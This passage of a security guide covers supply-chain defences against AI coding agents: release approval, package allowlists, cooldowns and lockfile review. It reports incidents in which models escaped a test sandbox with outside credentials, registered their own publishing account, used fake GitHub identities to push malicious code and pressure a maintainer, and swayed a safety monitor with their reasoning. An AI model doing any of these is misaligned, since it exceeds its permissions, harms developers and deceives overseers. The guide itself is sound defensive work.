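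A credential may be a risk even if it is outside the agent's working area. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of these only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

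An agent may also be able to publish without holding a credential. Many projects have a build system that publishes a release whenever someone adds a version tag or merges a change to the main branch. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from that build system without a stored token. An agent that can add the tag, or edit the file that controls the build, can trigger a release, so the organisation has to restrict those permissions too.

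Withholding credentials may not stop an agent from publishing, since Mythos 5 had no PyPI credential at the start and registered its own account. Network rules can help. PyPI uses different addresses for uploads and downloads, so a firewall can block uploads and allow downloads. npm uses the same address for both, so the organisation needs a proxy that allows installations and blocks publishing requests. Neither rule prevents an agent from pushing code to a repository and referring to it directly as a dependency. To prevent that, the organisation would have to limit which repositories the agent can write to and which ones its projects can install from.

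An instruction not to publish is worth giving, but it is a weak substitute for these restrictions. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the message. These replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so an instruction in a fresh coding session may work better, but it would still be unwise to rely on one that the agent read hours earlier.

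### Human approval of each release

If agents do maintain packages, a person can approve each release before it reaches the registry. The agent writes the code, and the build system publishes it once the person has approved it.

On npm, a package's owners can require two-factor authentication for publishing and disallow access tokens, so a person has to confirm a manual release with a second proof of identity. A build system that uses trusted publishing can still publish without this confirmation. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in late 2025 that it was working on staged publishing, in which a new release would wait until an owner approved it. A company should check whether its packages can use that feature before relying on it.

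PyPI requires two-factor authentication for accounts, but uploading with a token doesn't require anyone to enter the second factor. Human approval therefore has to happen in the build system. On GitHub, for example, a project can put its publishing job in a protected environment, name the people who may approve it and prevent the person who started the job from approving it. The project's owners can then set PyPI to accept trusted releases only from that environment. They also need to delete any old upload tokens, which would bypass the approval.

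A person can approve a release without checking it carefully, and someone who approves twenty a day will probably miss a model call. Showing the approver a diff between the files about to be published and those in the previous release would help. In the tampered version of Cline, a diff would have made the added install script easy to spot.

The approver should also read the code before the agent's explanation of it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems uses a language model to check transcripts for reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A human approver might be harder to persuade, but a release note that describes a change as "improved parsing" could have a similar effect.

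The organisation must also make sure that the approver really is a separate person. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that, in a different test from the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model used the accounts to pressure a real project's maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

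A rule requiring approval from two accounts could fail if an agent can create or control one of them. Approval rights should belong to named employees who sign in with something the agent cannot use, such as a physical security key. For the same reason, a second AI agent shouldn't count as an approver. Under a strict spawning ban, that agent might also need permission to run.

### Reviewing the package with the program

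Release approval covers the package, but the spawning ban may apply to the program that uses it, so a forbidden model call can easily pass both reviews. Package D's reviewer might accept the call because D is a general tool and other teams are allowed to use models. The invoicing program's reviewer might accept D because someone has already reviewed it. The invoicing program would then contain a forbidden call, even though neither reviewer had made an obvious mistake.

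Separate reviewers are useful if they pass on the relevant information. D's reviewer could record whether the package can call a model, under what conditions and with whose credentials. The invoicing program's reviewer would then compare that record with the program's rules. Each version of D would need its own record, because a record for 1.0.0 doesn't cover 1.1.0.

The program's reviewer should also see the source of any package an agent wrote as part of the change. The simplest way to do this is not to publish the package. The agent can keep the address cleaner in a folder of the invoicing repository, where every line appears in the diff. If several programs need it, they can share one repository, and both npm and pip can install a package from a local folder. This doesn't suit every company, but it removes the problem without adding another check.

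If the package must stay separate, the change should name one exact version and link to the commit that produced it. The reviewer reads that commit as though its code were in the diff. They also need some assurance that the published file matches the commit, because an author can publish files that were never in the repository. A signed build record can help show that they match. The project should not accept later versions automatically, so that each new release of D produces a visible change and another review of its source.

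These rules depend on someone noticing that the agent wrote the package. If the agent published it openly, its command history should contain the publishing command, and the registry's records should name the account. An agent using a new account on a poorly logged machine could leave neither trace in the company's own records. The reviewer would see an unfamiliar package with a recent first release and few users, but many harmless new packages look the same. A cautious company could review the source of every such package, whoever wrote it, or use an allowlist to block these packages until someone has reviewed them.

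## Dependency allowlists

An allowlist is a list of the packages that a project may install. A check that enforces the list rejects every other package, so a reviewer doesn't have to recognise a suspicious name in a diff. The check would reject Package D from the previous section because nobody had approved it.

A strict allowlist check covers every installed package, including direct and transitive dependencies, test tools and build tools. It identifies each package by name, version and hash, and the project passes only if every package is on the approved list.

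A weaker rule applies only to the names in the manifest. It is easier to run because nobody has to work out the full installed set. The table shows the result of each rule for the invoicing program.

| Situation | Names in the manifest only | Full set by name, version and hash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds A. The list contains only A 1.4.2 and `tax-rates` 4.0.2. | Pass | Fail: B and C are not on the list |
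| The company approved A and B last year, before they used models. B 3.1.0 now arrives and brings in C. | Pass | Fail: B 3.1.0 and C are not on the list |
| Someone replaces the file for A 1.4.2 on a private registry. | Pass | Fail: the hash has changed |
| The list contains the installed versions of every package, including B and C. | Pass | Pass |

In the second situation, a list of names that covered the full set would also block the change, but only because C is new. If B 3.1.0 contacted the provider with its own code, every name would already be on the list, and only the version number would reveal the change. An entry may need several hashes, because one version of a Python package can have separate files for different operating systems.

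A pass means only that someone has accepted every file in the project. As the last situation shows, the program can still make model calls if that person approved B without reading it. The check also covers only what the project installs, so it would not have found OpenClaw, which the tampered Cline release installed outside any project, or a skill in a developer's personal folder.

### Where to enforce the list

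The earliest place to enforce an allowlist is the agent's own software. Some coding agents support hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points in the agent's work and can block an action. A hook can check a manifest edit or an install command against the allowlist before the package manager downloads anything or runs an install script.

However, a hook that reads only the manifest applies the weaker rule. To apply the strict rule, it must first have the package manager resolve the full set of packages, which is possible without running any of their code. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, a study of the security checks in the JavaScript package manager pnpm, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had pnpm resolve 1,997 npm packages by writing only lockfiles, with install scripts disabled. A hook also checks only the actions it monitors, so one that looks for familiar install commands may miss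 a package installed by a script the agent runs.

A proxy registry sits between the company's machines and the public registries and serves only approved packages. If package A depends on package B and B is not approved, the installation fails, whoever started it. This covers transitive packages and tools that an agent downloads to run once and never adds to a manifest. The company also has to block direct connections to the public registries, and it needs separate rules for Git repositories and plain web addresses. A shared proxy may let the invoicing program install a package that was approved because the customer-service team needs it for a chatbot. Separate proxy settings for each project would prevent this but take more work to maintain.

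A required check on the pull request compares the lockfile with the list and blocks merging until the check passes. The check is tied to a project, so it can apply the invoicing program's own rules. But an agent has usually installed the package and run the tests before it proposes a change, and either step may already have called a model.

The build machine is the last place to check packages against the allowlist. It downloads the packages for the finished product and can stop the build if any file isn't listed. This catches anything that changed after review, including new releases in a project that keeps no lockfile, but it can't undo a model call on a developer's machine.

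If the ban covers development and testing, the company needs the proxy, because the pull-request check and the build machine's check come too late and the hook is too easy to miss. If the ban covers only the finished product, those two later checks can do most of the enforcement. A hook is useful in either case because it keeps the agent from building on a package that a later check will reject.

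### A test of blocking at the moment of writing

*YUL* offers some evidence on how agents respond when a hook blocks them. The hook looked up every package the agent declared. It blocked the edit and returned a correction if the package didn't exist or the declaration ruled out the latest release. The researchers wrote 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, another coding agent. They ran each task three times with the hook and three times without it.

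Without the hook, Opus declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs and DeepSeek in 54 of 139. With the hook installed, the agents started with an outdated version in the same numbers of runs, but 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

The hook tested whether packages were up to date. It had no information about what a package does, so it would have accepted an up-to-date model client. The result still suggests that agents usually correct a rejected entry when the hook offers a replacement. An allowlist may have no replacement to offer, in which case the agent would have to write the code itself or ask a person. The study didn't test how agents react to a refusal that offers no replacement.

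The study also provides little evidence about npm and PyPI, the two registries discussed most here. Neither agent declared an outdated version in any run on either registry, so the hook had nothing to correct. Of the 96 runs that started with an outdated version, 58 involved GitHub Actions (reusable steps for build systems) and 28 involved Maven, a package system for Java.

In two of the five failures, both Opus runs, the dependency was in a part of the manifest that the tool could not read. In a third, Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility. The other two came from DeepSeek, which sometimes mistook the hook's message for a prompt injection because it named releases newer than the model's training data. Opus never voiced this suspicion, and Claude Code instructs its model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode presented the same text as an error from the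 file-writing tool, without identifying its source. An allowlist hook's message should therefore identify the hook and the rule it enforces.

The tool allows commands that give no version, such as `npm install react`, but an allowlist hook would have to reject them or insert the approved version. An allowlist also couldn't rely on the tool to fully read manifests that are programs, such as Python's `setup.py`, which can assemble its list of dependencies while it runs. Checking the installed packages avoids this problem.

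### Who may change the list

If the list is an ordinary file in the repository, the agent can add C to the manifest and to the list in the same change, and the check will pass. An agent can do this without intending to evade the ban. If it reads "C is not on the approved list" in an error message, it may well conclude that the fix is to add C to the list.

The agent should be able to read the allowlist but not edit it. A company can keep the list in a separate repository or in the proxy's settings, and let only named employees approve changes. It has to protect the hook's configuration, the file that defines the pull-request check and the package manager's registry address in the same way, because a one-line edit to any of them could switch off a check. The agent can still propose a new entry and explain why it needs the package.

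Government advice from spring 2026 supports this arrangement. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence, and their cyber security agencies wrote joint guidance on AI agents. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The document itself, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends that organisations:

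- check that third-party components come from trusted sources and are up to date
- maintain a trusted registry of those components
- restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verify that these are secure
- prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

The agencies were writing about the components of an agent system, such as the tools an agent calls, not about packages an agent adds to an invoicing program. Their reasoning still applies, because an agent that can edit its own allowlist can extend its own privileges. They also warn about tools and agents that load new packages while running. A lockfile check can't catch those packages, but a proxy can if the download goes through it.

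The guidance also uses "trusted registry" to mean a list of known agents, and recommends denying access to any agent that isn't on it. That would help if a separately installed agent such as OpenClaw tried to reach a protected system under its own identity. It would do little about the call in package B, which runs inside the invoicing program and uses that program's credentials.

The agencies suggest using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy before the main agent carries them out. A company with a strict spawning ban would have to make an exception for the checker, or use a person or a conventional program instead.

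### Labelling entries that call a model

A company may want to allow package C in its customer-service chatbot and forbid it in the invoicing program. A single list of approved packages can't express this, but a label on each entry can. The entry for the new release of B might look like this:

```text
package:        package-b
version:        3.1.0
hash:           (the hash of the published file)
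calls a model:  yes, if its own rules cannot parse the text
credentials:    the project's provider key
reviewed by:    (a named employee, with the date)
```

The invoicing program's rule would then reject any package labelled "yes". The label needs more values than "yes" and "no", because many libraries call a model only if the developer turns the feature on. The entry for such a library should name the setting. New entries should start as "unknown", which the check should treat as "yes".

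Each label should describe only the package's own code. A contains no model call, but it passes text to B, which does. If the check covers the full installed set, B's label is enough to stop the invoicing program, and A can keep the label "no". Under the weaker rule, someone would have to label A for everything it depends on and revise that label whenever B changed.

A person who has examined the code should assign the label. The author's documentation is a good place to start, though many authors don't mention every default. For a large package, examining the code may mean searching for web requests and prompts and reading only the relevant parts. A tool that suggests labels can save time. The agent can collect evidence, but it shouldn't assign the label, for the same reason that it shouldn't edit the list.

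A new version needs a new label, because a label for B 3.0.5 is no evidence about B 3.1.0. The reviewer can compare the two releases and read only what changed, which for the tampered Cline release was a single file. Some labels can become wrong without a new version:

- A package sends text to its author's server, and the author starts using a model there.
- An administrator changes a setting that turns a model feature on.
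- The company changes its rule, for example by deciding that embeddings count as model calls.

In the first case, the company has nothing new to inspect, so it needs to give packages that rely on their author's server a separate label and occasionally check with the author.

### Waiting periods for new releases

A project with a waiting period, or cooldown, ignores each new release until it reaches a minimum age, which gives other people time to discover a malicious release first. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents in which attackers had used stolen publishing credentials. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. The incidents all come from public write-ups, so they can't show how a wait performs against attacks that nobody has noticed. A one-day wait would probably also have kept out the malicious releases described in the previous sections,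 since the Mythos 5 package was online for less than an hour and the Nx and Cline releases came to light within half a day.

Waiting is much less effective against model calls. B 3.1.0 is a legitimate release that nobody would withdraw, and it makes the same call on its eighth day as on its first. The delay gives the company time to examine and relabel B, but it helps only if someone does that work.

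A strict wait obstructs an agent that publishes its own package, D, because the agent can't publish and install it in the same session. Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default, but according to Santos-Grueiro, the default accepts a younger release if no matching release is old enough. It would let D through because every release of D is young. From version 11.1.3, a wait that the project sets explicitly is strict, and pnpm also rechecks the lockfile during installation unless the project turns that check off.

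Adoption was still low in early 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use GitHub's update bot, Dependabot. By the end of April, ten months after GitHub released the feature, 135 of them had set a wait, and none had abandoned it completely. Seven days was by far the most common choice. Security was at least part of the motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one, and 43 projects had added the wait after an automated security tool warned them that they lacked one.

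Dependabot's wait delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A coding agent that runs an install command doesn't go through Dependabot, so the company also needs a wait in the package manager or the proxy. npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun offer one for JavaScript, and uv offers one for Python.

A waiting period also conflicts with the hook in *YUL*, which rejects any declaration that rules out the latest release. *YUL* notes that cooldowns keep projects on old versions longer. If a package released an update yesterday and the company waits seven days, the hook would require a version that the package manager blocks. To avoid this, both checks should target the newest approved release that has passed the waiting period. Urgent security fixes need a way to skip the wait, such as an exemption for one exact version that a named person approves.

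### How many decisions to expect

The work an allowlist creates depends on how often agents ask for something new. Twist and Zhang found that 29.5% of agents' pull requests imported a library and 1.3% added at least one dependency. An import alone needs no decision if the library is built into the language or already approved. Of the dependencies that agents added, 75.0% came with a version.

Those 13 requests add about 80 dependencies, because an agent that creates a new project adds many at once. About 60 of the 80 have a version. Even those 60 need some work, because the study counts a range such as `pandas<2.0` as a version, though a range doesn't identify one file.

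*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, which proposes a test for agents called DepDec-Bench, implies a much heavier load. Of the 53,277 dependency changes in its larger count, 45% were additions, 25.5% were updates and 29.5% were removals, which need no approval. The table converts both studies' figures to decisions per 1,000 pull requests.

| Per 1,000 agent pull requests | Twist and Zhang | DepDec-Bench study |
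|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added | 80 | 714 |
| Versions updated | Not counted | 404 |
| Decisions for the allowlist | At least 80 | 1,118 |

If we assume each decision takes 15 minutes, the decisions would take 20 hours on the lower count and about 280 on the higher one. The earlier differences in method may explain only part of that gap, so neither figure is reliable enough to plan with. A company would do better to count the dependency changes in its own agents' requests for a month.

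How often agents add dependencies also depends heavily on the programming language. In Twist and Zhang's data, agents added about 172 dependencies per 1,000 Python requests, compared with 13 per 1,000 for TypeScript and JavaScript.

A company has to examine each package version only once, however many projects use it, and this saves work because projects often add the same packages. The 2,128 additions in that study involved only 1,119 different packages. Transitive dependencies add work, as in the invoicing example, where one new manifest line required three entries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of packages behind a typical application at dozens to hundreds, so the first review of an existing project may be the largest job. A company could start by importing all its installed packages with the status "unknown" and first reviewing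 those that can send web requests.

Monitoring approved packages for malware seems to take little time. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a malware detector that monitored 1,596 Python packages in use at a large software company for 37 days. It produced an average of 1.24 false alarms a day, which the researchers considered a few minutes' work. The detector was designed to find malicious code, so a company would still have to check for new model features separately.

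### Slower work and outdated versions

Allowlists can slow people down. An agent that needs an unapproved package on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday. This would be fairly rare by Twist and Zhang's count, in which 987 of every 1,000 requests add no direct dependency. A project that constantly updates its packages would be delayed much more.

A more serious problem is that lists go out of date. If reviewers fall behind, the project stays on old releases with known security flaws. *YUL* cites earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. This is a correlation, and badly maintained systems probably have other problems too, but it is a good reason not to freeze a list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that an incomplete or outdated allowlist may give agents access they should no longer have. For example, a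 list may still include packages that no project uses, and a company can remove these entries automatically.

Strict rules can also block fixes that a project needs. pnpm has an optional rule, separate from its waiting period, that refuses a release if its publication records are weaker than those of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. A single release caused 14 of the failures: a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of `semver`. Of the 4,516 public repositories he found with the rule turned on, 994 had made an exception for that exact release. An allowlist would need the same kind of narrow exception, because exempting the whole package would also let in any later release.

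Agents don't choose dependency versions especially well on their own. In the *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* data, 2.46% of the versions that agents added or updated to had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.64% for human developers. This comparison is weak because the humans may have been working on different tasks. A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a list of reviewed versions would have offered a safer option in most of those cases.

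Asking a model to make safer choices may not achieve the same thing. Wang and colleagues had ten language models answer 1,000 Python questions and specify the versions of the libraries they used. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers that specified versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Adding safety instructions to the prompt made no meaningful difference, but supplying the versions from outside substantially reduced the problem. These models were answering questions rather than working as agents that could consult a registry, which probably explains part of the gap between these rates and the 2.46%.

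A strict list is therefore easiest to justify for a program like the invoicing one, which changes slowly and doesn't need a language model. For a research team that tries new libraries every day, it may be less work to let agents install what they like in an isolated environment with no provider keys and no route to a model, and apply the list only when code moves into a product.

In either case, the company has to limit the number of decisions to what its reviewers can handle. A reviewer facing 1,118 decisions will start approving packages unread and recording "calls a model: no" without checking. Reviewing routine updates once a month would help, because a package that released four versions that month would need one decision instead of four. Security fixes can go through separately on the day they appear.

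## Reviewing the lockfile

Many projects have no package allowlist, and those that do need someone to decide what goes on it. In both cases, the lockfile is a good place to start the review because it includes the packages that nobody on the project chose.

### What an entry contains

In npm's `package-lock.json`, the entry for package B from the invoicing example would look roughly like this:

```json
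"node_modules/package-b": {
  "version": "3.0.5",
  "resolved": "(address of the file on the registry)",
  "integrity": "sha512-(88 characters)",
  "dependencies": {
    "package-c": "^5.1.0"
  }
}
```

The first line is the folder where npm installs the package, including the package's name. `resolved` is the download address, `integrity` is the hash, and `dependencies` lists the packages B needs, with the version ranges it accepts. If B had an install script, the entry would also have a `hasInstallScript` field. npm adds other details, such as licence and funding information, which make the file long.

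Python tools have used several different formats. Cannon (2024), in *PEP 751*, proposed a standard one called `pylock.toml`, which the Python project accepted in March 2025. Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support* has an example from Pipenv, a Python package manager. Here is one entry, shortened:

```toml
[[packages]]
name = 'requests'
version = '2.28.1'

[[packages.wheels]]
url = '(address of the file on PyPI)'
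size = 61805
hashes = {sha256 = '(64 characters)'}
```

The Python entry gives the file's size, which npm's doesn't. It has no flag for install scripts, because installing a wheel (a ready-built Python package) doesn't run the package's code. Installing from a source archive does run the package's build code, so reviewers should look for entries that offer only a source archive.

Pipenv's example doesn't list the packages that `requests` needs, although the format has an optional field for them. Without that list, a reviewer can't tell from the lockfile why a transitive package is there. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares seven package managers. npm, pnpm, Cargo (for Rust) and Poetry (for Python) record each package's own dependencies. Pipenv's older format is a flat list that doesn't separate direct from transitive dependencies.

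### What the hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single byte of the file changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-512 hash. When npm downloads B again, it hashes the new file and compares the result with the hash in the lockfile. If they match, the file is identical to the one the lockfile entry was made from.

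A matching hash doesn't show what the package's code does. If B 3.0.5 called a model when the agent first installed it, a match only confirms that the package still contains the same call. The hash doesn't identify the package's author either, which requires checking the package's provenance.

A match also doesn't prove that the file came from the registry. Anyone who can edit the lockfile can change both the address and the hash, and npm would then install the substituted file without an error. Reviewers are unlikely to notice. None of the developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed looked at hashes during code review, because they trusted the package manager to check them. A person can't learn anything from reading 88 random-looking characters, so a program has to compare the hashes with a trusted copy.

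### A procedure for comparing two lockfiles

A short script can do most of the review. It needs the lockfile from before the change and the one from after it.

1. **Compare the lockfiles.** List the packages that are only in the new file (added), those that are only in the old file (removed), and those whose version, address, hash or list of dependencies differs (changed).
2. **Find the path to each added or changed package.** Start with the direct dependencies in the manifest, follow their dependencies, and continue until you reach the package.
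3. **Flag packages that need a closer look.** Flag any added or changed package that is a known model client, depends on one at any depth, has an install script, or comes from an address outside the approved registry.
4. **Regenerate the lockfile.** On a trusted machine, start with the old lockfile, make the same change to the manifest, and let the package manager write a new lockfile. Compare the result with the lockfile in the pull request.

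Comparing the lists of dependencies in the first step is easy to overlook. If the project already had package C for an approved purpose, an update that made B use C would add C to B's list of dependencies without adding a new entry for C. The script would flag B because it compares those lists.

Someone has to maintain the list of model clients. It should include agent frameworks and starter bundles as well as providers' official libraries. A company that labels its allowlist entries can reuse those labels here.

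Checking addresses can reveal a package that someone has slipped into the lockfile. The Hacker News describes a campaign called graphalgo, in which attackers posed as employers and gave job applicants coding tests. In recent versions, every package in the test project's lockfile came from the npm registry except one. That package was deep in the list, and its `resolved` address pointed to a file in a GitHub repository the attackers had set up. A script would find such an address immediately. If a project deliberately installs a package from Git, the address still identifies the exact commit, because npm records the full commit hash even if the manifest names only a branch.

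Recent versions of npm also reduce the risk from scripts and unusual addresses. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the release of npm 12 in July. By default, this version doesn't run dependencies' install scripts or install packages from Git repositories or other web addresses. A project can allow particular scripts in `package.json`, so a reviewer would see the permission in the manifest diff. However, an agent can add that permission as easily as a dependency, and machines with older versions of npm may still run the scripts automatically. A company should also test whether the new default blocks an altered address in the lockfile like the one in graphalgo, where the dependency otherwise looked like an ordinary registry package.

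Two Rust developers in the interviews by Gamage and colleagues already regenerate lockfiles when they review other people's changes. One of them repeats the contributor's edit to the manifest and checks that the lockfile changes in the same way. Starting with the old lockfile matters because a lockfile generated from the manifest alone would pick up every new release since the last update. Even then, a new version of a package may have come out since the agent ran its installation. npm's `before` option avoids this by ignoring releases after a chosen date.

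The agent shouldn't be able to modify the trusted machine, which should hold no provider keys or publishing credentials. The machine should write only the lockfile and run no install scripts. Git dependencies should also be turned off. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that these dependencies could run code during installation even with install scripts disabled.

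### The invoicing program with realistic numbers

The original invoicing example had only three new packages, but a real model client usually depends on others. Suppose the program had 412 packages before the agent added A, and the agent also updated some of the old ones while it was working. The comparison might look like this, with all counts invented.

| Result | Packages |
|---|---|
| In the old lockfile | 412 |
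| Added | 23 |
| Removed | 4 |
| Changed | 11 |
| In the new lockfile | 431 |
| Flagged as a model client | 1 (C) |
| Flagged for depending on a model client | 2 (A and B) |
| Flagged for an install script | 1 (a package that C needs) |
| Flagged for an unusual address | 0 |

If each npm entry takes about 12 lines, the raw diff is nearly 400 lines long. The script reduces this to four packages and the path from A through B to C. The reviewer can then open B, find the call and decide whether the company's rule allows it. If it doesn't, the agent can look for an address cleaner that doesn't use a model.

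Regenerating the lockfile produces an identical copy, which shows only that the agent's lockfile is a genuine result of installing A. C is in both copies because A depends on it. The fourth step would have missed the model call, and the third would have missed a falsified hash on an otherwise ordinary package.

### PromptMink and the second layer of packages

A review has to go beyond direct dependencies. In an incident from February 2026, a commit to `openpaw-graveyard`, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency, added the package `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. The commit listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The package offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code of its own, but it depended on `@validate-sdk/v2`, which collected secrets from the user's machine and sent them to attackers.

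Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes the packages to a hacking group linked to North Korea. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, named the campaign PromptMink. It involved stealing credentials and, later, source code, but no reported model calls. The packages were arranged as in the invoicing example, with the harmful code one level below the new direct dependency. A reviewer who read that dependency carefully would have found nothing wrong with it.

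The attackers took advantage of that separation. `@solana-launchpad/sdk` was harmless when they first published it, and they added a malicious dependency only in version 1.0.2. npm removed that dependency on 7 October 2025, and the attackers republished the same code that day as `@validate-sdk/v2`. A new version of `@solana-launchpad/sdk` then depended on the replacement, so the package that developers knew kept its name and reputation.

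The two malicious packages had different hashes in Pezo's list even though their source code was identical, presumably because each published file included its package's name. Someone who searched lockfiles for the first package's hash would have missed the second.

If the trading project kept a lockfile, the comparison would have listed `@validate-sdk/v2` and the path to it. The flags might not have helped, since the package wasn't a model client and came from the ordinary npm registry. Its number of users would have been a better clue. Pezo found that the attackers listed their malicious dependencies alongside very popular packages, so sorting the new entries by popularity would have left only a few to inspect.

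The jump in package size would have been another clue. In February the attackers hid their code in a large executable file, and `@validate-sdk/v2` grew from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes. npm's lockfile doesn't record package size, so a script would have to get it from the registry.

Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to appeal to coding agents. That is plausible, but he gives only two examples of anyone using the packages: the trading project and a bot that posted on a social network for AI agents that it had used `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether agents were easier to fool than people.

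### Long diffs and hidden files

All five npm and pnpm users whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed found lockfiles too long and hard to read, and one said Git had trouble displaying all the changes. A Poetry user said reading the diff was annoying and not very useful. The Rust and Go developers didn't complain about readability, and one Go developer's file usually fitted on a single screen. The researchers suggest pnpm to JavaScript developers who want to read lockfile changes themselves. Its lockfile is shorter than npm's, though it leaves out the download addresses.

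The 15 interviews help explain why people skip lockfiles but can't show how often they do. Reliable figures on that seem to be lacking.

Agents could make the diffs longer. One npm user told the researchers that people usually fix installation problems by deleting the lockfile and the installed packages and reinstalling everything. An agent that did the same could update hundreds of packages in one change, and a new model client would be easy to miss among them. A reviewer can reasonably reject such a change and ask the agent to add A without updating anything else.

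Some reviewers see a lockfile's diff only if they ask for it. GitHub uses a program called Linguist to identify generated files and hides their contents in diffs by default. Linguist's documentation, RubyDoc.info's *Class*, lists the lockfiles of npm, pnpm, Cargo, Poetry, Pipenv and uv as generated. Forgejo, which is code-hosting software, also hides various lockfiles, according to its *Programming language detection*.

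The choice depends partly on each package manager's community. In *Syntax highlighting for deno.lock*, a discussion about the JavaScript tool Deno, a contributor explains that GitHub stopped treating `yarn.lock`, the Yarn package manager's lockfile, as generated, and that some communities believe people should review these files.

GitHub explains that a project can use its `.gitattributes` file to choose which files are shown by default in diffs. Showing the lockfile is an easy improvement. But an agent could use the same setting to hide an ordinary source file, so a reviewer should question any change to `.gitattributes`.

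### What GitHub's dependency review shows

GitHub's dependency review is easier to read than the raw diff. It marks each package as added, updated or removed, and reviewers open it with a button above the lockfile. GitHub puts packages with known vulnerabilities first and lists the others alphabetically, so C would be in an alphabetical list of 38 packages. The documented display doesn't include hashes, download addresses or install scripts.

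GitHub's dependency review action can do this review automatically and fail a pull request. The main settings in GitHub's *Configuring the dependency review action* cover vulnerabilities and licences, not model calls. But the action can also block packages by name, and since version 4.3.0, according to GitHub's *Releases*, a single entry can block every version of a package. A company could set up a basic check within an hour by listing known model clients.

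That check would stop C but would miss any client not on the list. As with an allowlist, the company should keep the agent from changing the settings. It should also make sure `warn-only` is off, because that option lets the check pass even when the action reports a problem.

### Missing and ignored lockfiles

Some projects have no lockfile to review. Gamage and colleagues examined 4,859 active open-source projects and found that 81.4% had committed a lockfile by March 2025. Almost every Go project had one, but only 3 of the 323 projects that used Gradle, a build tool for Java, did. About 89% of JavaScript projects (1,709 of 1,916) had an npm or pnpm lockfile. The study included only fairly popular projects with at least ten contributors, so these figures may not apply to a small company's internal programs.

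New projects are more likely to lack a lockfile. Only 62.6% of the projects in the study had committed one within six months of starting. If there is no lockfile, a reviewer can generate lockfiles from the old and new manifests and compare them, but the next installation may still use different versions. It is better to have the agent commit a lockfile before it adds anything else.

A committed lockfile is useful only if the installation follows it. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve B 3.0.5 and the build could install B 3.1.0. If the manifest and lockfile don't match, `npm install` resolves new versions that fit the manifest without warning. `npm ci` stops with an error instead, so build machines should use it. `pipenv install` can also ignore the locked versions and update the lockfile without warning, which the `--deploy` option prevents. Poetry stops by default if the two files don't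 match.

When a library's maintainers commit a lockfile to their repository, programs that depend on the library don't use it. Even if A had a lockfile, the invoicing program's package manager would choose versions of B and C again. Four of the six interviewed developers who didn't commit lockfiles gave this as their reason. One said a lockfile would create a false sense of security, because the library's users would still get other versions.

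npm used to let a package include a lockfile for its own dependencies in a file called `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, but npm ignores that file from version 12. A review of A's lockfile is therefore no substitute for a review of the invoicing program's. An organisation that publishes a library also can't use its own lockfile to promise its customers that their installations will contain no model client.

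### Changes without a new package

A package can download more code after installation. The Hacker News reports that the malicious npm package `express-session-js` fetched its main program from a website for storing text. The lockfile's hash covered only the package itself, so the attackers could have changed the main program without affecting the hash. A legitimate package could fetch its prompts or settings in a similar way and start using a model without a new release.

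Some packages also contain other packages. For example, B's published file could include a copy of C. If B's author declares the copy, npm lists it with an `inBundle` flag, and the script can find it by name. If the author pastes C's code into B instead, the lockfile has no entry for C.

A lockfile comparison probably misses model calls most often in ordinary updates. If B 3.1.0 contacts a model provider with its own code, the comparison shows one changed package and flags nothing. To find the call, the reviewer has to compare the two published versions of B, for example with `npm diff`.

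Comparing 11 updated packages this way could mean reading thousands of lines. A reviewer with limited time could start with packages that process text or already send web requests, since a new model call is more likely there than in a package that rounds numbers.

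## Package provenance

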